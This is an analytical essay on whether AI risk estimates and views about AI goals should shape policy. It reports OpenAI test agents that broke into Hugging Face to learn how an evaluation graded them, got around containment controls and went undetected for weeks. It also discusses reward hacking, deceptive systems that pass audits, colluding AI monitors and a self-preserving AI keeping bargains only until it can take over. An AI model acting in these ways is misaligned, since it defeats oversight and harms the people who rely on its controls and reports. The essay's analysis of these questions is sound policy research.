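A sceptic in the 2023 forecasting study made the first two premises sound obvious. This participant, whom Rosenberg and colleagues quote in a footnote, wrote that the policy response should be the same for a 1 per cent and a 25 per cent chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying, because both figures "easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". Another sceptic said that people in their group considered 1 per cent a high risk, and a third objected to the label, saying that they were concerned about risk too.

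The remark is about the death of most of humanity. The sceptics' median for existential catastrophe was much lower, at 0.12 per cent, and the participant might not have said the same about a probability that small. The groups were closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as very low human well-being. The medians were then 30 per cent for the sceptics and 40 per cent for the concerned.

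The remark can't be true of every policy, since the pause in the earlier example had a threshold of 5 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about people applying such reasoning to drastic measures. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they point out that with billions of lives at stake, a 1 per cent risk would seem to justify draconian measures such as stopping AI development. The sceptical forecaster may not have meant to endorse that conclusion.

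The remark is right about cheap measures, and some of these could suit even people whose estimates are close to zero. In the same essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say governments should choose policies that fit a range of risk estimates and "are on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". The reporting rule would meet that standard if accident reports also revealed enough ordinary faults in AI products to repay the cost of writing them. Its threshold would then fall from 0.05 per cent to zero, so even Claire, whose estimate is 0.0000001 per cent, could vote for it, and the second premise would no longer be needed.

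Government expertise in AI probably belongs in this category, since officials need it to deal with fraud and cyberattacks anyway. But a measure can fail the first premise even if its designers think it suits every future. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States prioritise measures that help it avoid disaster regardless of the course AGI takes, such as making the AI ecosystem more resilient and developing ways to counter adversaries' AI-enabled weapons. The second measure would be expensive, and people who fear an arms race might think it increases the risk. If they are right, no estimate is high enough to justify it.

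### Whether probabilities should guide policy at all

Applying a threshold requires a usable estimate to compare with it, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there is none for existential risk from AI. They say that a forecaster can justify a probability with similar past events, as car insurers do, or with a trustworthy model, as astronomers can partly do for asteroids. In their view, AI forecasters have neither and must rely on their own judgment, and their estimates differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it too low to distinguish from zero on a graph.

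A track record also cannot show whose judgment to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 per cent. With a logarithmic score, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be reasonably sure of detecting that the other is better. A person could therefore exaggerate tiny risks for a whole career without being found out.

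One reader of the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor have no basis for saying that restricting AI development would probably increase it. They might answer that we can know the direction of an effect without knowing its size. Their rule for choosing policies is harder to defend. A government that adopts only measures that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible makes the same choices as one that has concluded that the risk is negligible. The AI Futures Project makes a similar objection, and compares the attitude to that of people who thought in early March 2020 that a coronavirus pandemic was too speculative to worry about.

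Narayanan and Kapoor's best defence is their view that a state can't legitimately restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so anyone who wants restrictions has to justify the estimate behind them. Two people could agree about how little is known and still disagree about who has the burden of proof. That is partly a disagreement in attitude, in Stevenson's sense, and better forecasting won't remove it.

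In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) asks what range of risk estimates a policy should be compatible with. She used to work at the Forecasting Research Institute and was at Metaculus when she wrote, and she thinks that a word like "negligible" leaves that range unclear. In her example, someone puts the risk at one in a million, but would raise that to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day, which they think has a 1 per cent chance of happening. These figures are inconsistent, because 1 per cent of one in a thousand is one in a hundred thousand, already ten times the starting estimate. The error helps her case, since nobody could have caught it if the person had said only that the risk was negligible and that a cyberattack would worry them.

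She also cites forecasts of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The Metaculus community gave it a 34 per cent chance in mid-December 2021 and 70 per cent on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before it happened. This shows that forecasts of an unusual event can be useful when nobody has a good model. But countries have invaded one another many times, and the question was due to resolve within about a year, so the example doesn't tell us much about forecasts of extinction by 2100.

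This argument makes little difference to whether people support the least burdensome measures. People who trust the probabilities will find that their estimates are above the threshold, and those who don't can use Narayanan and Kapoor's rule to choose many of the same measures. The argument matters for measures that would be justified if the risk were 5 per cent but not if it were zero.

### When the explanation matters

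An accident in 1988 illustrates the third premise. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program to gauge the size of the early internet. A bug made it copy itself out of control, and it halted about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident*, an essay from 2026, argues that this accident allowed institutions to prepare for a range of malicious attacks, even though the program itself was not meant to do harm.

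The essay compares the worm with the events of July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". This wording attributes the goals to the tasks, not to the models.

Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, objects to a popular account in which the agents felt frustration and sacrificed themselves for the swarm. She sees no evidence that they experienced anything, and thinks such stories distract from OpenAI's failure to act on warning signs it had seen months earlier. In her view, the danger is inadequate safeguards, and someone who believed the story about sacrifice would presumably want better safeguards too. Olson also reports that OpenAI's investigation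 pointed to extreme persistence on difficult tasks. Such persistence is close to having a goal in the behavioural sense, even if the agents had no feelings.

The explanation matters more when someone has to take the blame. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that investigators who focus on the models' behaviour rather than the design environment and management's decisions could end up building the company's defence for it. Managers look unlucky if the explanation is that an agent went rogue, but negligent if it is that they switched off protections and ignored warnings.

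The third premise is true of a rule that requires companies to report accidents, since the report can contain the same facts under either explanation. It may be false of a law that makes companies pay for accidents only if they were careless. A legislature could avoid this problem by making companies pay whatever the cause, much as some laws hold a dog's owner responsible for a bite regardless of why the dog bit. Engineers would still need the right explanation to know what to repair.

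### Whether the measures would work on a system with goals

The fourth premise is the weakest. An auditor's test shows how a system behaves during the test, which may be a fair sample of its behavior elsewhere if it has no goal that gives it a reason to act differently. A system that has such a goal and can tell when it is being tested may pass and then behave differently outside the test.

In the joint article, the two sides disagree about how important alignment is. Narayanan and Kapoor call it helpful but expect other means of control to help manage the effects of AI. In the earlier *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say that controlling AI without aligning it doesn't seem particularly hard and needs no scientific breakthrough. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agree that such controls work on weaker systems, but they expect them to fail on much stronger ones, so they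 think alignment is extremely important for those systems.

The AI Futures Project's reply explains why with a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens. In the joke, a good password will probably protect you unless your enemy is Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency, in which case nothing will. In ordinary security, you can assume that your opponent has limited resources and that some parts of your system, such as the spam filter, are certainly not plotting against you. An intelligence service can't assume this about its own staff, so it also has to consider their loyalties. The AI Futures Project thinks that securing powerful AI will be more like the intelligence service's problem. It accepts that auditing and monitoring might work indefinitely if AI stays unintelligent and "unagentic", so its view of their effectiveness explicitly depends on what AI systems turn out to be like.

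A second problem is that AI systems used to guard other AI systems might collude with them, in which case adding more guards of the same kind wouldn't help. In one branch of *AI 2027*, China and the United States rely on misaligned AIs to defend themselves against each other, but the AIs ignore their instructions and make a deal.

Yet the argument can survive the loss of its fourth premise, at least for cheap measures. Suppose that the reporting rule removes 2 per cent of the risk if AI systems have no goals, but much less if they do, because they hide their accidents. The legislator's risk estimate is also much higher in that case, at 20 per cent. At the earlier cost of one hundred-thousandth of a catastrophe, the rule would be worth having if it removed only 0.005 per cent of the risk. It could lose more than 99 per cent of its effectiveness and still deserve her vote. (She would be foolish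 to think that it was enough.)

This calculation assumes that a measure does no harm when it stops working. But a company might trust a system because it passed an audit, and then let it run unsupervised. In that case the audit would have made things worse, and a higher risk estimate would be a reason to oppose it. To prevent this, the joint article recommends treating every system as possibly misaligned, whatever the tests find, but a company with a deadline might not follow that advice.

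### Agreement without shared reasons

The joint article attempts what Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, calls an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on a course of action although they reject one another's reasons for it. Three people might support a law to protect a rare frog because one thinks that humans have duties to nature, one hopes it will lead to a new medicine and one likes frogs. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a standard example on a larger scale.

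Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI policy in 2021. They wanted people concerned about present harms, such as biased algorithms, to cooperate with people concerned about much more powerful future systems. For example, both groups could favour more care in publishing research that is easy to misuse, one because criminals might use it and the other because of what later systems might do. Stix and Maas think such agreements make sense when a disagreement looks intractable and a decision is urgent. They contrast the nanotechnology researchers of the early 2000s, whose public quarrel may have reduced their political influence, with the scientists who opposed missile defences and helped prepare the way for the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

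They also describe how such agreements go wrong. People may not notice the conditions under which their agreement will break down, or may end a conversation that would have led both sides to prefer a different policy. Worst of all, they may agree on a principle so vague that it requires nothing, such as that developers should ensure responsible AI development, instead of agreeing on something specific, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

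By this standard, the joint article is uneven. Auditing during training and protection for whistleblowers are close to being policies, though somebody would still have to decide who pays the auditors and what happens if a system fails. "Important to invest in research" is too general to be a policy, because both groups can agree with it and still give opposite advice to a foundation with a fixed budget. Before the joint article, they had disagreed about where research money already goes. Narayanan and Kapoor had called for more research on the risks that matter if AI is a normal technology. The AI Futures Project replied that Narayanan and Kapoor's side already had most of the resources, with at least ten papers at major AI conferences on subjects like bias and fairness for every one on catastrophic misalignment. It said Microsoft had over 400 employees working on responsible AI, and estimated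 that all companies together had about 125 alignment researchers.

RAND, an American research organisation, has published a more abstract attempt at common ground. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) say that to benefit from AI, humanity needs an ecosystem in which humans and AI coexist and humans keep meaningful agency, and a global security architecture stable enough to let people build that ecosystem. Yuan (2026), introducing the paper to Chinese readers under the same title, highlights its claim that neither the United States nor China wants a future in which it can no longer decide its own course. These points might be a good start for diplomats, but a person who wants to halt AI development and one who wants to win the race could both accept them, so their agreement is weak evidence that they would choose the same interventions.

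The agreement in the joint article may also be temporary. The article defines strong AGI roughly as AI that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best humans, but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their own view would have failed or stopped being useful if anyone built and deployed strong AGI within a decade. When the article came out, Kokotajlo's median forecast for its arrival was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035. Once strong AGI arrives, the three might want to hand some important decisions to AI, if researchers had rigorously shown that it was aligned or under adequate control. The AI Futures Project says that until then both sides should do whatever helps regardless of which view is right, but it expects them to disagree when a measure against one risk makes another worse or slows the economy.

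Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that there is a sensible position halfway between the two views. They think each is a whole way of understanding how technology affects society, and that mixing them risks self-contradiction. Even finding cruxes has been difficult. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, treats recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, as a main point of disagreement. For Narayanan and Kapoor it hardly matters, because they think the obstacles to powerful AI lie mostly outside the laboratory. However, the four-premise argument requires only that both views recommend some of the same measures. Narayanan and Kapoor say that common ground on policy is more important than agreement in beliefs, but warn that even the easy measures will be very hard to achieve.

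### Since the agent incidents

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), two of the people who had looked for common ground, responded in September with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, an essay of over 13,000 words. They present their view as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities, and observe that the safety community has largely treated the incidents as a crisis for alignment. They describe OpenAI's agents as having hacked Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. This description explains the agents' behaviour by what they were trying to achieve, and a reader can find it natural without believing in a second species.

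Ball, Kokotajlo's co-author from 2024, had by then joined OpenAI as vice-president of strategic futures. According to *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident*, he found it exceptionally troubling that the agents had operated undetected for weeks, but was more worried that malicious people would soon deploy such swarms on purpose. The failure to detect the agents is a problem for the proposals he made with Kokotajlo, because a company can't disclose what it hasn't noticed. Deliberate misuse is a danger whether or not AI has goals of its own.

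Some of the joint article's shared predictions already look too cautious. One was that AI might match expert humans on most existing benchmarks, including a set of interactive puzzles called ARC-AGI-3, by 2027 or 2028. When the puzzles came out in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5 per cent. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the new model scored 62.7 per cent in the standard setup and 99.9 per cent in one that used features designed by OpenAI.

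They also expected that in early 2029 AI still wouldn't be able to discover new science independently. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model with *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many have proofs that a computer can check, but OpenAI says the others could contain errors. People can also dispute whether mathematics is science or how independently the model worked. If the work does count as independent scientific discovery, the prediction failed more than two years before the date it was made for.

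The authors also predicted that before strong AGI, AI would mostly function as a tool and wouldn't be able to operate autonomously for long periods. That is hard to reconcile with agents that went unnoticed for weeks, unless each agent's work counts as a separate short task. Their prediction that strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029 is still open.

The incidents also expose a gap in the agreement's wording. Under the agreement, people shouldn't give AI systems dangerous amounts of power or let them control critical systems. But OpenAI's agents got into parts of the company's research infrastructure without permission, by getting around the controls meant to contain them.

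## Choices that do depend on whether AI systems pursue goals

Accident reports and outside audits are cheap enough that people can support them without agreeing on whether AI systems pursue goals. That question matters more for decisions that commit more money or close off more options. The answer can change a person's estimate of the risk, of how much of the risk a measure would remove, or both. A change in the estimated risk moves it relative to the decision threshold, c/r, while a change in the measure's estimated effectiveness moves the threshold.

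### Hidden goals or erratic errors

Suppose a foundation can fund only one of two research teams. One searches AI models for hidden goals picked up in training. The other tries to make models fail less erratically. If models have no hidden goals, the search will find nothing, so the foundation is in much the same position as the donor with two programmes.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which kind of failure to expect, in a project that began in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic. They had each model answer the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

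Error = Bias² + Variance

Error-incoherence = Variance / Error

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Incoherence ranges from 0, for a model that gives the same wrong answer every time, to 1, for a model whose errors are all inconsistent.

The measure can rate a better model as far more incoherent because its few failures are exceptions to its usual result. On a single software test scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, a model that passes nine times in ten has an error of 0.1, of which 0.01 is squared bias and 0.09 is variance. Its incoherence, the share of its error due to variance, is therefore 0.9. A model that passes only once in ten has the same variance but an error of 0.9, so its incoherence is 0.1.

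The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. On all of these tasks, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Because harder questions take longer, the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Those that ran longer than the question's median were more incoherent than shorter ones, but about equally accurate.

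Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more coherent than smaller models' on easy general-knowledge questions but less coherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

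Averaging several attempts reduces variance. With o4-mini on the science questions, variance was inversely proportional to the number of attempts averaged. But averaging helps little once an agent has taken an action that is hard to reverse, such as deleting the wrong files.

Hägele and colleagues take all this as evidence that future failures may resemble industrial accidents. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. Their ethics statement suggests more attention to unpredictable accidents, but their main advice is to worry relatively more about badly specified goals and about reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. They divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what the designers intended. They expect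 the first of these and the variance to shrink as models improve, which would leave mistakes in the objective itself. They would therefore move some effort away from restraining a perfect optimiser with a goal nobody gave it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them fit this advice better than they fit the example of the distracted AI.

The most detailed criticism came from the blogger RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. He pointed out that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost perfectly incoherent by the paper's definition, though it would hardly ever go wrong. He added that coherence stayed the same or rose with model size in most of the experiments. He also objected that the small imitation optimisers missed their target because they lacked ability, which is little evidence about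 a system that is able to do what people want but does something else. Finally, he thought the study largely assumed away deceptive systems. A system that behaved well in every test because it was waiting for an opportunity would make few errors of either kind.

One of the researchers agreed with some of this. They accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name, and conceded that some of the writing overstated what the results implied for superintelligence. Their online summary now describes the relationship between intelligence and incoherence as inconsistent.

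The finding about length is sturdier, but it also has critics. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the answer options than a short one can. If so, the questions cause the extra scatter, and it would appear whichever model answered them. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues that "incoherence" covers at least three kinds of failure with different causes and fixes. A foundation that wanted to reduce erratic errors would still have to decide which kind to work on.

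Even a perfect measurement of incoherence wouldn't settle how to divide the money, because it counts failures regardless of how much harm they do. Suppose 99 per cent of failures are erratic and 1 per cent come from a consistent hidden goal, but each failure from a hidden goal does a thousand times as much harm as an erratic one. Hidden goals would then cause about 91 per cent of the harm. The study is a reason to fund some work on reward hacking and accidents, but a weak reason to stop looking for hidden goals, particularly since the models it tested date from the summer of 2025 or earlier. For the foundation, whether AI systems pursue goals affects both the estimate and the effectiveness of the research.

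### Capable systems without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wants to build very capable AI that has no goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) called it Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It would explain what it observes and estimate probabilities, and would have no preference about what happened next. They proposed using it to help human scientists, check the actions of less trustworthy AI agents, and help build more intelligent AI safely.

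Bengio thinks both stages of ordinary training produce unintended goals. Models first learn to imitate human writing, which may teach them human drives such as self-preservation. They are then trained to produce answers that people rate highly, which rewards them for their effect on people. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a change at each stage.

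The proposed system would learn from records of who claimed what. If a newspaper says that a bridge is safe, the training data would record that the newspaper made this claim and when, and the system would have to work out how likely the bridge is to be safe. The system would also learn to explain a person's stated wish to survive rather than copy it. Training would never reward a prediction for its consequences, so two forecasts that fitted the data equally well would score the same, even if one caused a panic and the other calmed everybody.

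The predictor would also estimate how much each of its answers would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer, and the surrounding program would withhold any answer that raised them too far. To cause a disaster, a bad predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Bengio and colleagues argue that such predictors are very rare among possible predictors and that nothing in the training would favour them. They prove that the chance of getting one is small if these and other assumptions hold. They haven't yet supplied an algorithm for turning raw text into the required records, and their proof doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse.

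One objection is that people can easily turn such a system into an agent. For example, a program that only rates chess moves can play chess if someone makes the moves it rates highest. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged this in 2025 and described how someone could do it by repeatedly asking the system what to do to achieve a goal, carrying out the action, and reporting what happened. They feared that bad actors would do this for military or economic purposes, and thought preventing it would require security measures and laws as well as technical guardrails.

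Bengio now plans to do something similar. When the podcast host Rob Wiblin told him in April 2026 that the world wants agents, he answered that an honest predictor could estimate whether each possible action would achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. Choosing actions on that basis would make it an agent, and he believes that similar mathematics can show it to be safe. He had already presented non-agentic AI as a possible path to safe agents in a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an arrangement in which an ordinary program might propose installing a software patch and the predictor would forecast the consequences.

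The objection changes what the proposal offers but doesn't defeat it. If the mathematics holds, the resulting agent's only goals would be those in instructions that people can read, though people could still write terrible instructions. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* is more pessimistic and argues that the system would have the same kinds of alignment failure as agents.

If ordinary training produces hidden goals, Bengio would replace it and, in the meantime, stop companies from using untrusted AI to design its successors. If it doesn't, he loses the main reason for the project, since ordinary models could already serve as honest tools. But he would need to be very sure, because he told Wiblin that even a 1 per cent chance that everyone dies is unacceptable. A finding that cut his estimate from 20 per cent to 2 might not change what he does.

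The plan's success depends more on a second question about goals, which is whether a system can become extremely capable without acquiring any. If it can't, Scientist AI will fail however carefully people build it. Bengio has grown more confident that a system can be this capable without goals, and this has changed his view of the risks. He now thinks that a small group using AI to establish a worldwide dictatorship may be more likely than accidental loss of control, partly because he sees a way to prevent such a loss of control.

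### A halt to superintelligence

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that governments should prevent anyone from building superintelligence. They say that companies grow AI systems by training and don't understand the result. In their view, training a system to succeed at hard tasks makes it behave as though it wants things, because success requires finding ways past obstacles. They argue that the goals it ends up with will differ from those its trainers intended, much as evolution gave people a taste for energy-rich food but people then invented calorie-free sweeteners. A superintelligence with strange preferences, they say, would have uses for the matter and energy that people need to live, and people would lose any fight over them.

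"Wanting" here describes only behaviour, but the argument does depend on the system steering towards outcomes. Without that assumption, the argument gives no reason to expect the system to take resources from anyone.

They propose a treaty that would put large collections of AI chips under international monitoring. They suggest limiting anyone without monitoring to as few as eight of the most advanced chips of 2024. The treaty would also ban publishing research on more efficient AI methods, and countries would have to be willing to destroy a data centre that broke the rules.

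Such a treaty would work about equally well whether or not AI systems have goals, because inspectors would be counting chips. What the answer changes is the estimate. Suppose the halt costs a fifth as much as the catastrophe and removes 80 per cent of the risk, which gives a threshold of 25 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain of disaster if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, so they are far above it. If they became sure that superintelligence would have no goals, and their estimate fell to the 6 per cent that the 2023 contest essay gave to AI's other dangers, the same halt would no longer be worth its cost. (The cost and effectiveness are invented, and the two of them may think other dangers greater than the essay does.)

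Evidence about today's models is unlikely to bring them to that point, since their claim is about what further training will produce. The case for a halt also doesn't depend on AI having one consistent goal. In the comments on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a reader who wants a very long ban on AGI said he would expect disaster even if the first superintelligence was very incoherent. He compared humanity to an ant colony beside a more capable neighbour. Even without a grand plan, if the neighbour has any opinions about what things should be like, the ants' opinions soon won't matter. This argument assumes only that the system would have values of some kind, which is a weaker assumption than that it would be a perfect optimiser.

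### Resilience to misuse

In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead recommended resilience, meaning preparations that limit the damage when something goes wrong. They would put defences where an attack arrives. For example, the best protection against fraudulent emails written by AI is to filter incoming mail, secure browsers and train staff. Trying to stop AI from writing persuasive emails would also stop people from using it to write honest ones.

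*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, recommends three defenses against engineered diseases: screening orders for synthetic biological material, tracking dangerous substances, and having trusted experts look for gaps by trying to make dangerous compounds. To defend against cyberattacks, it recommends extending AI-assisted testing and rewards for reporting faults to schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies.

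Kapoor and Narayanan argue against restricting AI itself by contrasting it with nuclear weapons. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons was very expensive, but it was somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They say AI has no such bottleneck, and freely downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones. A government that relied on restrictions would have to keep tightening them, and one breakthrough in cheap training could make them useless. They also point out that automated tools for finding software faults have outperformed unaided people for years, and that these became mainly tools for defence even though anyone could download them. They admit that earlier transitions were painful, and recall that 15-year-olds once took down leading shopping sites.

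The case for most of these security measures doesn't depend on whether AI systems pursue goals, because a well-secured hospital computer is harder to break into both for a criminal using AI and for an AI acting on its own. The original essay makes the same point, and both sides can accept these measures.

The exception is a fourth group of measures in that essay, which includes releasing open models, making AI widely available for defence, and having several regulators compete. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that these could make a superintelligence harder to control. Suppose that releasing open models would lower the risk by one percentage point if AI systems don't pursue goals of their own and raise it by three points if they do. Releasing them would then lower the risk on balance only if the chance that AI systems pursue such goals is below 25 per cent.

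Narayanan and Kapoor would cautiously adopt these measures now and prepare to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. Their threshold for concern is uncontrollable superintelligence, so a weak system with goals wouldn't worry them much. They call catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that we don't know whether the true risk is zero but research might tell us. A discovery that powerful systems reliably pursue hidden goals would presumably change their advice about open models, as well as their risk estimate if they were willing to give one.

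### Product or agent

When an AI system causes harm, the law can treat it as a product, like a car with faulty brakes, or as something closer to an employee or a company. In September 2025, US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers for defective design or inadequate warnings. The bill would apply whether or not a system has goals, so a chatbot that encourages a teenager to harm himself could be defective in either case.

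In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose letting some future AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for damages, so that humans and AI systems would each have more to gain from trade than from conflict. They consider a capable AI whose goals conflict with those of humans. People have a reason to switch it off or retrain it, so it has a reason to act against them first. People can work that out, which gives them a further reason to move quickly. Salib and Goldstein don't base the proposal on the systems' feelings.

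If AI systems have no goals, these rights would accomplish nothing, because the systems would have no reason to want property or keep a bargain. Product law would then be the sensible choice. If the systems have goals, product law would still encourage companies to be careful, but a lawsuit against the company wouldn't give the system a reason to behave. Whether AI systems have goals therefore affects both the risk of conflict and how well each legal approach works.

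Bengio and colleagues give a good reason to doubt that rights would be enough even then. Agreements tend to last while neither side is sure it could win a fight, so a self-preserving AI might keep to a deal only until it was strong enough to take over. They compare such an AI to an invasive species, which may outcompete the native ones. If they are right, the proposal would work for systems strong enough to be worth bargaining with but too weak to win.

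The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and two legal scholars raised a different problem in 2017. If a machine is legally responsible for what it does, its owner can use it to avoid liability. This danger exists whether or not the machine has goals, and it is a reason to keep the developer liable even if a legislature also gives the system rights.

### Other people's reasons

Each choice so far has a proponent for whom AI goals matter, but others support the same choice for reasons that have little to do with goals. The clearest example is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support.

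The signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, as well as the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist. The statement's preamble lists worries about economic obsolescence, loss of freedom, national security and extinction. Bannon had warned earlier that year that AI would wipe out entry-level office jobs. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who also signed, complained about companies using AI to hook people on worthless content and sell advertising.

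If researchers proved that superintelligence would have no goals of its own, Yudkowsky and Soares would lose the central part of their argument. Someone who signed the statement because of concern about job losses would have no reason to change their mind, since a superintelligence without goals could still do everybody's work. Bengio would probably fall somewhere between them, because the proof would address one of his worries but not the danger of dictatorship. The statement's condition about scientific consensus would be easier to meet, but its condition about public support might not be.

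Signing a statement is easy, so it doesn't show that all of these people would accept the treaty in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Someone worried about jobs might prefer a tax on automation to inspections of every large data centre. People who signed the same statement could easily disagree about what law should follow from it, and some of those disagreements would be about whether AI systems pursue goals.

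People can also support the other choices for reasons that don't depend on whether AI systems pursue goals. A company that sells coding agents would pay to reduce erratic errors because its customers complain about them, whatever it thought about hidden goals. A government might fund Scientist AI mainly to speed up medical research. The journalist Derek Thompson, to whom Kapoor and Narayanan replied in their 2026 essay, based his support for restricting AI companies on examples of cyberattacks and biological risks. *AI is Not Normal Technology* says that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct for the opposite reason to theirs. It argues that because AI isn't normal, the West must not slow down its defences while its adversaries improve their means of attack.

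The table therefore gives only the position of the named proponents. "Goals" means the systems' own goals. Where the proponents haven't said what they would do, the entries are inferred from their arguments.

| Choice | Proponents | If AI systems pursue goals | If they don't | What the answer changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research money | Hägele and colleagues | More work on finding and restraining hidden goals | More work on reward hacking, badly specified objectives and accidents | Both the estimate and effectiveness |
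| Scientist AI | Bengio | Replace ordinary training, and use the predictor to check agents | Much less need for a replacement | Both, and the plan fails if great capability always brings goals |
| A halt to superintelligence | Yudkowsky and Soares | An international treaty that limits AI chips and research | The main argument for a treaty fails | Mostly the estimate |
| Resilience to misuse | Narayanan and Kapoor | Keep the defences, but reconsider open models if the systems could become uncontrollable | Keep the defences and promote open models | Both, but mainly for open models and similar measures |
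| Legal responsibility | Salib and Goldstein | Let some systems own property, make contracts and sue | Treat them as products | Both the estimate and effectiveness |

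## Survey evidence on whether views about AI goals predict policy preferences

Yudkowsky and Bengio each base their strategy on a view of AI goals. The connection between such views and policy preferences may be weaker for most people in the field, who haven't published a strategy. *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) is an essay on the dispute between people concerned about present harms and people concerned about AI escaping human control. It says the main difference between the two groups is arguably how likely they think uncontrollable agents are, and that this contributes to their disagreements about how to divide resources and which regulations would be proportionate. If so, surveys should find that people who expect AI to have goals of its own want different policies from people who don't.

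### Field's nine statements

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, came closest to testing whether views about AI goals predict policy preferences. Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10 per cent) responded. Most of the people invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about 100 were PhD students. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship programme where Field did the study.

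To write the questions, Field transcribed 42 interviews in which another researcher, Vael Gates, had presented AI experts with the standard arguments for existential risk. Field used Claude to extract the experts' main objections and turned the top nine into statements. Respondents rated each one from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the share of all respondents who agreed, then the average rating in each group.

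| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare of their own that we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
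| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

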